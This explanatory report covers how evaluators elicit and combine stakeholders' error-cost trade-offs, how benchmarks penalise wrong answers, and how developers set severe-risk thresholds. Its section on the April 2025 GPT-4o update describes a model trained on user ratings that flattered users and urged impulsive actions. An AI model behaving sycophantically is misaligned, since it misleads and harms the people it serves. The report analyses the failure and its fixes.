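Pairwise choices produce the most precise answers, but only to the question the researcher chose to ask. If Amsterdam had given its Participation Council a metric elicitation test, every member would have received a value of k, including those who thought the city should not build the system. An option to reject both systems would at least have recorded their objection. Menus have a similar limitation. Nobody in the first credit study picked statistical parity from the menu, but in the second it was part of the most common combination. Only two people wrote that combination, so this might be chance, but people can want a criterion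 alongside another even if they reject it on its own.

Judging single cases is the easiest task to explain, since stakeholders only have to say whether a particular applicant should have got the loan. But judging one applicant at a time never makes them choose between false alarms and missed cases. They can object to every error of both kinds, so researchers still have to infer how they would weigh one kind against the other.

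*How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) proposes a method between asking people about single cases and asking them about totals. It estimates how much imprecision a user will accept from classifiers that may name several possibilities when unsure. The user sees two classifiers' answers to a small set of cases and picks the classifier they prefer. Suppose one classifier gives a single correct answer in 80% of cases. The other does so in only 65%, but in another 20% it names two possibilities, one of them correct. Per 100 cases, the second classifier gives 15 fewer single correct answers and 20 more pairs containing the correct answer, so someone who prefers it must value such a pair at more than three quarters of a single correct answer. Each further choice halves the range of possible values, as in metric elicitation.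 The researchers have tested the procedure on datasets, but not on people.

An evaluator with enough time should probably begin with open interviews to learn which errors people worry about, what they need to know to compare those errors, and whether they accept the system's purpose. The evaluator can then use pairwise choices to measure the trade-offs that remain. In the cancer study, participants asked for information about side effects and the stage of the disease only after making their choices. Interviewing them first would have allowed the researchers to provide that information beforehand.

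### Detecting unreliable answers

An evaluator can describe setting A as finding 90% of people with the condition or as missing 50 of them. Both descriptions are true, but one may make A sound better. To check whether the wording affects the answers, evaluators can give each description to a random half of the participants. If the two halves end up with very different values of k, it does, and neither value is safe to use. The choice of examples can also affect the answers. Lopes de Souza and colleagues point out that a user who sees only cases in which the more precise classifier is right will always prefer that classifier.

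Wording and rounding can also affect the answers. Some participants in the cancer study who knew about machine learning took "labelled as high risk" to mean the true diagnosis, so Hiranandani suggests "predicted" instead. He also recommends showing results for 10,000 people or more, because many pairs look identical when shown per 100. Rounding can also change what a choice means. Per 100 people, setting A's results round to one missed case and ten false alarms, and setting B's to two of each. A choice between the rounded results would show whether k is above or below 8, whereas the unrounded results put the threshold at 5.07.

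Evaluators can test comprehension with pairs in which one system makes more errors of both kinds. Hiranandani's participants practised on one such pair. Someone who clicks at random will pass a single check half the time, but five in a row only about 3% of the time. Repeating a few early questions later shows whether people answer consistently. Timing can also help. Hiranandani noticed that people took longer over close pairs, so someone who answers every question equally fast may not be weighing the options.

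Hypothetical stakes are harder to deal with. Yokota and Nakao cite work by Srivastava and colleagues in which people put accuracy ahead of fairness more strongly for detecting cancer than for predicting the severity of flu symptoms, so answers about one use may not carry over to another. People also tend to think a system fairer when it decides in their favour, so in the first credit study the researchers did not tell participants how the model would rate them. Withholding the rating reduces self-interest, but it also removes part of what distinguishes affected people from everyone else. An evaluator could recruit people who have had a missed cancer, people who have had an unnecessary biopsy and people who have had neither, and compare their answers. Where records exist, the evaluator can also check stated trade-offs against real decisions, such as how many patients at a known risk agree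 to a biopsy.

Before using participants' answers, the evaluator should tell them what those answers imply. For example, the evaluator could tell a participant with a k of 31 that the clinic would follow up everyone with a risk above about 3%, and that most of those people would be healthy. Some participants will want to change their minds. In the first credit study, 10 of the 26 participants revised their priorities by the end of the session, mostly by moving one item. A revised answer may be a better guide to what someone wants than their first, but the evaluator should keep both, since the participant may have changed it to match what the researcher seems to expect.

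## What to do when stakeholders disagree

An evaluator who knows which trade-offs each stakeholder would accept still has to combine their answers into one decision. Averaging is the obvious method, but the average mostly reflects the larger group when one group is much larger than another. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) measured this effect in three surveys about using AI to decide welfare claims, with 3,249 participants in the US and UK.

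In the first survey, 987 Americans, about a fifth of them claimants, chose between a public servant and an AI program that would decide claims one to six weeks sooner than the usual eight weeks but wrongly reject 5% to 30% more of them. Participants scored each of 36 combinations of time saved and added wrongful rejections from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest answered as they thought the other group (claimants or non-claimants) would. A second survey asked 1,462 people in the UK, nearly half of them claimants, about the benefit Universal Credit. For each week saved, people answering for themselves accepted about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections in the US and about 5 in the UK.

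| Average difference, in points out of 100 | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' scores for the AI were lower than non-claimants' by | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Non-claimants overestimated claimants' scores by | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Claimants underestimated non-claimants' scores by | 4.8 | 0.9 (could be chance) |

Claimants made up 21% of the Americans who answered for themselves, so the overall average was 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points from the claimants'. In the Max Planck Society's summary, Dong calls the idea that the average opinion represents everyone "a dangerous assumption".

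Non-claimants were also poor judges of what claimants wanted. American non-claimants expected claimants to like the AI about as much as they themselves did. British non-claimants earned 3p for each prediction within five points of the right answer, yet they predicted only about a quarter of the real gap between the two groups. Larger payments might have improved the predictions. Knowing a claimant or having claimed another benefit made no measurable difference.

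The gap between the groups is small compared with the differences within them. When the AI was as fast and accurate as the public servant, British scores had a standard deviation of 29 points. If scores vary that much in both groups, a randomly chosen claimant would like the AI more than a randomly chosen non-claimant about 45% of the time, so one claimant on a committee can't represent the views of all claimants. The average score for this AI was 45, slightly in favour of the public servant, so some of the resistance to it isn't about speed or accuracy.

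In the third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed, while claimants judged non-claimants' interest in it fairly well. Claimants made the larger error on accuracy, underestimating its importance to non-claimants by 8.0 percentage points, while non-claimants overestimated its importance to claimants by 4.9. A minister who defends a faster but less accurate system by arguing that claimants need their money quickly may therefore be overestimating how much claimants would give up for speed.

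### How the unit can decide the result

Even when groups are equal in size, an average can depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Suppose the screening programme serves two equal groups, one that sets k at 2 and one that sets it at 10. The break-even point is k = 5.07, so the first group prefers setting B and the second prefers A. An evaluator could average k itself, the equivalent cost c = 1/(1 + k), or 1/k.

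| What the evaluator averages | The two groups' values | Average | Equivalent k | Setting selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 2 and 10 | 6 | 6 | A |
| c | 1/3 and 1/11 | 0.212 | 3.7 | B |
| 1/k | 1/2 and 1/10 | 0.3 | 3.3 | B |

All three calculations use the same answers from the same people. The result depends on how much each group has at stake, as in the earlier example of people who put k at 3 and at 10. Averaging k assumes that a false alarm is equally bad for everyone, while averaging 1/k assumes that a missed case is equally bad for everyone. Averaging c assumes that the combined harm of one false alarm and one missed case is the same for everyone.

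Averaging stakeholders' weights can also produce a set of priorities that nobody holds. If the split between the two largest groups in Yokota and Nakao's job-matching study is real, the average of their weights would be low for both precision and specificity. Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging could also marginalise the small groups with views on fairness.

### Averages and votes

The main argument for averaging is that it takes account of how strongly people feel. But it also rewards exaggeration. If one person in a thousand claims a k of 10,000, the average k rises by about 10, which could be enough to change the setting. Averaging c limits this effect, since c always lies between 0 and 1.

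Averaging people's weights can also leave a minority with less than its proportional share of decisions. *Moral Machine* was a website that asked people whom a driverless car should save in a crash. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used its data to learn a set of weights for each of 1.3 million people, with the aim of combining them into one policy. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studied what happens when a system averages such weights across a majority and a minority that each agree among themselves. In the paper's model, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes as the groups grow further apart. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes if the groups disagree about half of all cases, but only about 13% if they disagree about five cases in six. If both groups exaggerate their preferences until neither can gain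 by changing its answer, the majority wins every dispute.

A majority vote between A and B avoids the problem of units, because it depends only on whether each person's k is above or below 5.07. When there are many possible thresholds, taking the median also avoids the problem. If five people put k at 2, 3, 4, 8 and 10, the median is 4, and it stays at 4 if the last person claims a k of 1,000. The disadvantage is that 51% of people can get everything they want while the other 49% get nothing, even if the 49% have much more to lose. Feffer and colleagues also consider drawing one person by lot and applying that person's preferences to everybody. This gives a minority a chance of winning proportional to its size and gives nobody a reason to lie, but critics object that it leaves too much to chance.

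### Extra weight and minimum guarantees

People who bear the consequences of errors have a good claim to extra weight. This principle is easiest to apply to welfare, where claimants suffer both the delays and the wrongful rejections. In screening, ill people suffer from missed cases and healthy people from false alarms, so people on both sides of the argument bear the errors. Someone also has to decide how much extra weight to give. For A to win in the example, the group with a k of 10 would need over 38% of the weight if the evaluator averages k, and about 70% if the evaluator averages c.

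A minimum guarantee protects a group however few votes it has. For example, the programme could promise to find at least 80% of ill people in every group, which would rule out B if its recall were 60% in each. But if the programme also promised the other side that no more than 5% of healthy people would get a false alarm, A would fail too, and the programme would need a threshold between A's and B's or a better system.

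Another way to protect groups is to choose the setting where the largest loss to any group is smallest. The result again depends on the units. The group with a k of 2 loses the equivalent of 460 false alarms per 10,000 people like them under A, and the group with a k of 10 loses the equivalent of 740 under B, so the rule selects A. Measured in missed cases, those losses are 230 and 74, so the rule selects B.

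### Deliberation and individual choice

Deliberation can change the options as well as people's preferences. A group that fears missed cases and a group that fears needless surgery might both accept setting A if everyone flagged had a second, harmless test before any operation. They would not have found this option by calculating with k. Deliberation can also correct factual mistakes. But it takes time, favours people who are confident and can attend, and may end without agreement, in which case participants still need a voting rule.

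When a decision affects only the person who makes it, people may not need to agree. A doctor can apply each patient's own threshold, and a welfare office could let each claimant choose between a fast decision by AI and a slower one by a public servant. This works only if both options remain practical. If the office cut its staff after most claimants chose the AI, the wait for a public servant would grow, and people who needed money urgently would have to accept the AI's higher risk of rejection. Individual choice also fails when people have conflicting interests in the same decision, as in a police face search, where suspects and victims would want different thresholds.

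### Voting on food donations

The Pittsburgh nonprofit 412 Food Rescue matches surplus food from shops and caterers with shelters, food pantries and similar organisations, and volunteers deliver it. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, sometimes more than 100 times a day, and often picked a convenient one. As a result, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm that would spread donations more fairly, but sending food where the need was greatest could mean longer drives. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year helping 23 participants decide how to balance the two aims.

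1. Each participant chose between 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients, described by facts such as travel time, local poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. A computer learned a model of the participant's preferences from these choices.
2. Participants who continued also wrote their own scoring rules.
3. The 15 who finished the whole process compared their two models and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.
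4. For each donation, all 23 participants' models rank the available organisations. If there are 100, first place earns 99 points, second place 98, and last place none. This is called the Borda rule.
5. The system adds up the points and shows a dispatcher the top twelve organisations, and the dispatcher makes the final choice.

All but one of the participants who discussed the vote thought some groups should count for more than others. The researchers used the average of the weights these participants proposed.

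| Group | Participants | Group's share of the vote | Share per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 (one of them a couple) | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

Participants gave staff the most weight because staff knew the whole operation. As a result, each employee had about five times as much influence as a recipient organisation. This is the opposite of giving extra weight to those who bear the consequences of errors.

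The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its first choices with the dispatchers' decisions, as *WeBuildAI* reports.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index: 0 is equal shares, 100 is one organisation getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
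| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The more equal distribution is weak evidence for the voting procedure, because choosing recipients at random reduced the index even further, to 32. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas without longer drives, which is more impressive because random choice ignores need. But the researchers did not compare the algorithm with one built from the three employees' models alone, so it is unclear how much the other 20 participants changed the results. The test also used old records, and deployment was still only planned.

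Participants generally thought the process was fair, and several came to appreciate how hard the dispatchers' job was. One volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. An employee learned that volunteers cared less about travel time than she had assumed, and said, "I think you end up hearing from the people who care."

### What later work found

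*The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that participation can bring a system closer to local values. Other researchers have questioned parts of the method, including whether a model can reliably represent a person's views. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked 112 people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the same person's usual choice. Models trained on different sessions also made different predictions. A model built from one session may therefore misrepresent someone on the questions that people disagree about. Lee and colleagues reduced this risk by letting participants retrain their models, and 13 of them did. Changes of mind may also partly cancel out across a group, but Boerstler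 and colleagues did not test this.

One weakness of the Borda rule is that the result can depend on an organisation that has no chance of winning. Suppose three voters rank the organisations X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. X gets six points, Y seven and Z two, so Y wins, which is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last. But if Z closes for the day, X beats Y by three points to two, although nobody has changed their mind about X or Y.

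Stakeholders may also exaggerate their preferences, and Feffer and colleagues note that the Borda rule does not necessarily prevent this. Lee and colleagues thought it virtually impossible to benefit from exaggerating, because each model votes on many donations that nobody can foresee. Their argument is convincing for volunteers but less so for a small food pantry, which could train its model to favour small organisations every time.

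### Who sets the options, and who is missing

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) accepts that combining preferences can build trust when stakeholders have fairly equal power and resources. It uses San Francisco's school assignment system to show what can happen when they do not. Families ranked the city's schools, and an algorithm gave them the best places it could. The algorithm did not use machine learning, but it also aimed to satisfy stated preferences. Families without a car could not realistically choose distant schools, and many parents did not have time to research 72 elementary schools. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which no ranking of the existing schools could express. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated. The paper says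 the system created "only a facade of democracy". The school board voted to replace it in 2018.

The researchers also limited what the food project's participants could decide. They selected the facts that the models could use, based on earlier interviews with stakeholders, and they chose the Borda rule. Asked about the rule, one participant said, "I don't know what the alternative way to do it would be." Similarly, anyone who offers people only settings A and B has already ruled out every threshold in between.

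The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that the nonprofit had no contact details for these people, who also knew little about how donations reached them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The welfare surveys give reason to doubt such substitutes, although pantry staff meet their clients far more often than a typical non-claimant meets claimants. Nearly all the participants were white. The researchers attributed this to relying on volunteers and planned to recruit more widely. *RelAItionship Building*, by Kim, Balloli and colleagues, describes finding and engaging all the relevant groups as still a practical challenge for such projects.

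People can also take part without changing the final decision. Amsterdam's Participation Council won changes to Smart Check's variables, but the city went ahead with the pilot the council had asked it to stop. *The Right to AI* warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may tire people of participating. Organisers can check a group's influence by removing its votes, running the system again and counting how many recommendations change. If removing the donors' 11% changed almost none of them, the organisers should tell the donors before asking for more of their time. Votes that change many recommendations may still have little effect on decisions. One 412 Food Rescue employee said she might use the stakeholders' rankings to break ties between similar organisations.

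### The case for an explicit rule

Despite these objections, someone still has to choose a threshold if the screening programme goes ahead. Without a stated rule for combining preferences, that will be whoever configures the software. If the rule is written down, other people can challenge it. A patients' group could repeat the calculation, discover that averaging c instead of k had changed the setting from A to B, and ask for a justification. In San Francisco in 2014, a doctoral student simulated a proposed change to which pupils got priority in school assignment, and showed that it would hinder equal access to education. Policy makers rejected the change. He could test it only because the assignment rules were explicit.

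This argument supports having an explicit rule but doesn't show which rule is fair. A rule that only compares thresholds also leaves out the option of cancelling the programme. And a published formula is of little use to people who lack the data to check it or have no way to get it changed.

An evaluator can at least test whether the choice of rule matters by applying several rules to the same answers. If they all select the same setting, stakeholders can accept it without agreeing on a rule. If they don't, the setting has to be selected by a rule that someone with the authority to decide has chosen, preferably before anyone calculated the results, because once the results are known, people who want A can argue for averaging k and people who want B can argue for averaging c.

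## Choosing criteria for general-purpose models

People who argued about the screening programme, the police face searches or Smart Check knew what the system was for, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know what each user will ask it to do. One person may ask ChatGPT for a wedding toast, another for the maximum dose of a painkiller and a third for a computer program. A mistake in the toast is a nuisance, while a mistake in the dose could kill someone, so no single error-cost ratio fits the whole model.

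Developers and buyers compare models on shared benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes several groups that rely on these scores: developers looking for faults, buyers choosing a model, operators and regulators judging whether it is ready for use, and researchers studying what models can do. A hospital that buys a model only because it tops a leaderboard adopts the benchmark maker's view of how bad a wrong answer is, whether or not that view suits its patients.

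Anyone who combines several benchmarks into one ranking must also decide how much each one counts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a widely quoted Intelligence Index. In September 2026 it added a test of long office projects and another of reading long documents, dropped a science test that the best models had mastered, and gave more weight to questions it keeps secret. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that this made the index more realistic and harder to game. Those are good reasons, but a buyer who has no use for office projects now gets a less relevant ranking.

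### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer, deducts λ points for a wrong one and gives nothing for declining to answer. A model with probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average by answering. This is positive only if p is above λ/(1 + λ), so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds that value. This is the earlier threshold rule with k equal to 1/λ, because a wrong answer corresponds to a false positive and a needless refusal corresponds to a missed case.

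Suppose two models are each given 100 questions. The bold model gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The cautious model gets 60 right and 5 wrong, and declines to answer the other 35.

| λ | Confidence needed to answer | Bold model's score | Cautious model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 70 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 28.6% | 58 | 58 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 55 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 45 |

The bold model answers 35 more questions than the cautious one, getting 10 more right and 25 more wrong, so the ranking flips at λ = 0.4. Someone looking for a shop name loses almost nothing by reading a bad suggestion and should choose the bold model, while a pharmacist checking a dose should choose the cautious one. A test that reports only the share of right answers sets λ at 0, so guessing never lowers a model's score.

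*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) sets λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, at 1 for a test of 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and Claude 4.1 Opus got 36%, but GPT-5 also got about 49% wrong, compared with about 31% for Claude, so Claude scored higher. By these figures, GPT-5 was the better choice only for someone who set λ below about 0.16.

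Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that, under their rule, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. The rule also treats a nearly complete answer the same as no answer. If the correct figure is 24.8, a model that replies "25" scores 0, although many users would be satisfied with that answer.

### How often current models guess

The researchers also measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Their "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. In their 2025 results, the rate was 81% for GPT-5, 64% for Grok 4 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

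The hallucination rate differs widely between models, but it is easy to misread. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right, got 6 wrong and declined 4 would have a hallucination rate of 60%, yet only about 6% of its answers would be wrong. A model that got 20 right, got 16 wrong and declined 64 would have a rate of only 20%, but 44% of its answers would be wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra is a little like the first model, since it had the second-highest accuracy on the test. A buyer needs the counts of right, wrong and declined questions to work out how many wrong answers to expect.

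Scoring rules also give developers a reason to change their models. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributes the Google model's rise in the overall index partly to fewer hallucinations, which would not have raised its score under a rule with λ at 0. Its successor, Carbon, hallucinates more than Argon, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Carbon nevertheless ranked first on AA-Omniscience. Someone especially worried about wrong answers might still prefer Argon.

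No fixed λ is right for a model with many uses, so testing whether the model adapts to a stated penalty would be more useful. An evaluator could ask it the same questions several times, stating a different penalty each time. A model that guesses freely at a penalty of 0.1 and declines most doubtful questions at a penalty of 9 could serve both the shop owner and the pharmacist.

### Right once or right every time

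An average also doesn't show whether a model succeeds consistently. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

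Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time if its mistakes are independent. Mistakes can also cluster. For example, one model might always fail the same three questions in 100, while another has a 3% chance of failing each question.

| | Always fails on the same questions | Fails at random |
|---|---|---|
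| Right on a single try | 97% | 97% |
| Right at least once in four tries | 97% | Over 99.99% |
| Right on all four tries | 97% | 88.5% |

The single-try figure is enough for someone who reads every reply before using it, such as an office worker drafting emails. A programmer with automatic tests can run the model four times and keep whichever program works, so the second row matters more, and the random model is better. A company that lets a model process invoices unattended needs the third row and would do better with the first model, because staff can find out which invoices that model cannot read and give those to a person.

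Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five older models had got wrong in four attempts, and they kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. Because these questions are not typical, the 85.8% figure is a poor measure of how often models fail at everyday tasks, though it is useful for comparing models. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a company that processes only text has less reason to worry.

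*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent model, at 92.4%. The same model guessed on 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions that it could not answer correctly. A buyer who asks for "the most reliable model" could mean one that rarely makes mistakes on easy tasks or one that admits what it doesn't know, and would need a different test for each.

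### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Another way to set criteria for so many uses is to ask the users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after users in a trial responded well. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

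OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model writes replies, and several reward signals rate them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes highly rated replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting flattery.

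The weights on these signals work like an error-cost ratio. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply has the higher combined score as long as user ratings carry less than 43% of the weight. Above that, training favours flattery, even if nobody at the company chose this.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to some users and compares their reactions with those of others. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. The testers' impressions were the only grounds for holding back the update, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions.

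It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of a reply when they read it. If the model encourages a user to send an angry letter, the user may rate the reply highly but regret the letter a week later, and the person who receives the letter can't rate the reply at all. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It might have gotten a different result by asking the same users again after a month.

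It is less clear that testers' impressions should have prevailed. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI's account gives no figure for how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and a company that stopped every launch over vague unease would release very little. Some testers were also more concerned about changes in tone and style than about flattery.

OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. The most important change was its promise to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good and nobody could measure the problem precisely. Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users, could already block a release,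 but the company had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. The change gives staff the authority to overrule users' ratings, which makes the company more responsible for judging what is good for users.

Letting each person choose the model's personality would avoid some of these judgements. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, one default cannot suit everyone. However, the people flattery harms most may be the most likely to choose it.

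### Who controls the benchmarks

If companies cannot rely on users' ratings alone, benchmarks become more important, and so do the people who write them. Branford and Kraft argue that these people hold power without being accountable for it. Users have to take the scores on trust. Researchers have to chase high scores to win recognition, and well-funded institutions mostly set the terms. Work that the popular tests don't measure, such as improving models for less widely spoken languages, earns less credit.

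Branford and Kraft use the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression to describe these harms, and call them an avoidable structural injustice. They mean that the harms arise mostly from well-intentioned people following normal practice, but that powerful companies could change the practice and have not.

Critics have good evidence that benchmarks are partial. An analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks found that several contained too many questions about men and Western places. A review of 445 language-model benchmarks found that over half either used a contested definition of what they were measuring or didn't define it at all. Critics also describe a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, kept their partnership secret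 until the o3 announcement, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its model on the problems.

The evidence for the wider claims is weaker. A benchmark full of Western facts plausibly discourages companies from paying for other data, but Branford and Kraft argue this from incentives and do not measure the effect. They also say that many prominent benchmarks mislead the public into thinking AI is more humanlike than it is. In physics, however, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) concludes that flawed benchmarks had made the best models look substantially worse than they were. It reports an audit in which experts found incorrect reference answers, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all six benchmarks they examined.

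Esposito and Zhang (2026) similarly conclude in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that whoever controls the questions that can still distinguish the best models has considerable influence over what the public believes about AI's progress. A question helps distinguish these models only if it is close to the limit of what they can do. As models improve, they all solve the easier questions, and comparisons depend on a shrinking number of hard ones that few experts can write. Private companies have too little reason to pay for new questions because much of the benefit goes to others.

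The main reply to these criticisms is that shared tests let outsiders compare and check companies' claims. Without them, buyers would have little more than advertising to go on. Branford and Kraft accept that science needs some shared standards, and Esposito and Zhang say that scores make claims about AI "legible, comparable, and contestable". The physics audit is an example of such checking, as is *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). The paper closely reviewed 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a well-known benchmark, and found that 16 of the reference answers were wrong or physically impossible. Its researchers told the organisers. If the same share of answers were wrong across a whole test, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 84%, and a higher score might mean that the model had seen the answer key.

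Outsiders can find such mistakes only if they can read the questions, but developers can train models on public questions. Artificial Analysis keeps more of its questions secret to prevent this, which makes its mistakes harder to find. Kelly and colleagues compromised by publishing about a fifth of their questions. Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the questions in use secret while publishing the procedures, with independent oversight and public funding. Independent auditors could then inspect the secret questions in confidence.

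Seo (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, reports that South Korea's government used Artificial Analysis's private index to help judge companies competing to build national AI models. The companies were therefore competing partly on a measure that neither they nor the government controlled. Motif Technologies scored highest of the entrants on the index, at 47, but was eliminated in the overall assessment, amid arguments about whether companies were training models to do well on the benchmark rather than in general use. Doubts about the index grew in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored no higher than its predecessor despite widespread praise for its abilities. There were calls to reconsider using the index in the next round.

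### Tests written by professions and communities

One remedy is to have the people who know a use best write the test. *EuroExec* (2026) did this for the decisions of European executives, with experts judging models' answers. Even the most capable models barely exceeded a 50% solve rate on the easiest questions, and human experts did much better. A company director would learn more from this than from a general index, on which the same models look impressive. However, the result depends on what the experts consider good judgement, and executives might approve of a decision that their employees would not.

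Who writes the criteria matters as much as who applies them. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that rewrites harmful replies from a language model. Seven people chose the criteria in a workshop: three researchers who study how people use computers, two project executives and two software developers. They imagined what developers, project leaders and ordinary users would ask about the tool, then voted for fairness, faithfulness to the original reply, relevance, removal of harm and usefulness to a business. No ordinary users took part, so the researchers guessed what users would ask. The welfare surveys discussed earlier suggest that such guesses can be wrong.

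Candello and colleagues then asked 57 people to rate the rewritten replies. Ratings differed significantly by native language and experience working with AI. Participants also marked replies down for small grammatical errors that automatic measures tend to overlook. A company that hired only native English speakers as raters could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same tool. Because 49 of the 57 participants had experience with AI, the study cannot show what most of the public would think.

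Branford and Kraft want communities to run evaluations themselves, keep the benefits of their work and be able to intervene when they object to a system. Neither project meets these aims. Branford and Kraft doubt that open voting sites, where anyone can compare two models' replies, meet them either, because visitors do the work for free and companies use the results to improve their products. Community-run tests would be easier to fit to local needs but harder to compare with one another. A practical arrangement would be to use shared benchmarks to draw up a shortlist and local tests to choose from it. A community would still need money to run its test, and access to models before release if it wanted to influence them.

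### How developers set acceptable levels of severe risk

Local tests cannot determine how much risk of catastrophe to accept. A pharmacist can decide how many wrong answers to tolerate from a model, but a biological weapon made with a model's help could harm people who never used it. The acceptable level of risk therefore has to be the same for everyone, and developers have largely set it themselves.

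Developers of general-purpose models rarely express the risk they will accept as a probability, because nobody can reliably estimate how likely a model is to contribute to a disaster. Instead, they define levels of capability and specify safeguards for each. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model counted as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI could release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and its leadership decided what was sufficient.

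Such a rule depends heavily on what each model is compared with. OpenAI's framework compared the help a model gave with the help available from 2021 tools. If developers instead compared each new model with the best one on the market, every release could look like a small step, even if the steps together added a great deal of help. The framework also let OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so the level of risk it accepted depended partly on what its least careful rival did.

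The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to put such decisions in writing. Signing the code is voluntary, but it offers a way to show compliance with the AI Act's separate duties for these models. Signatories must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these they have to state and justify:

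- measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable;
- how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a margin for error;
- which safeguards each tier requires;
- when they expect to reach the next tier;
- whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to go ahead, and by what process.

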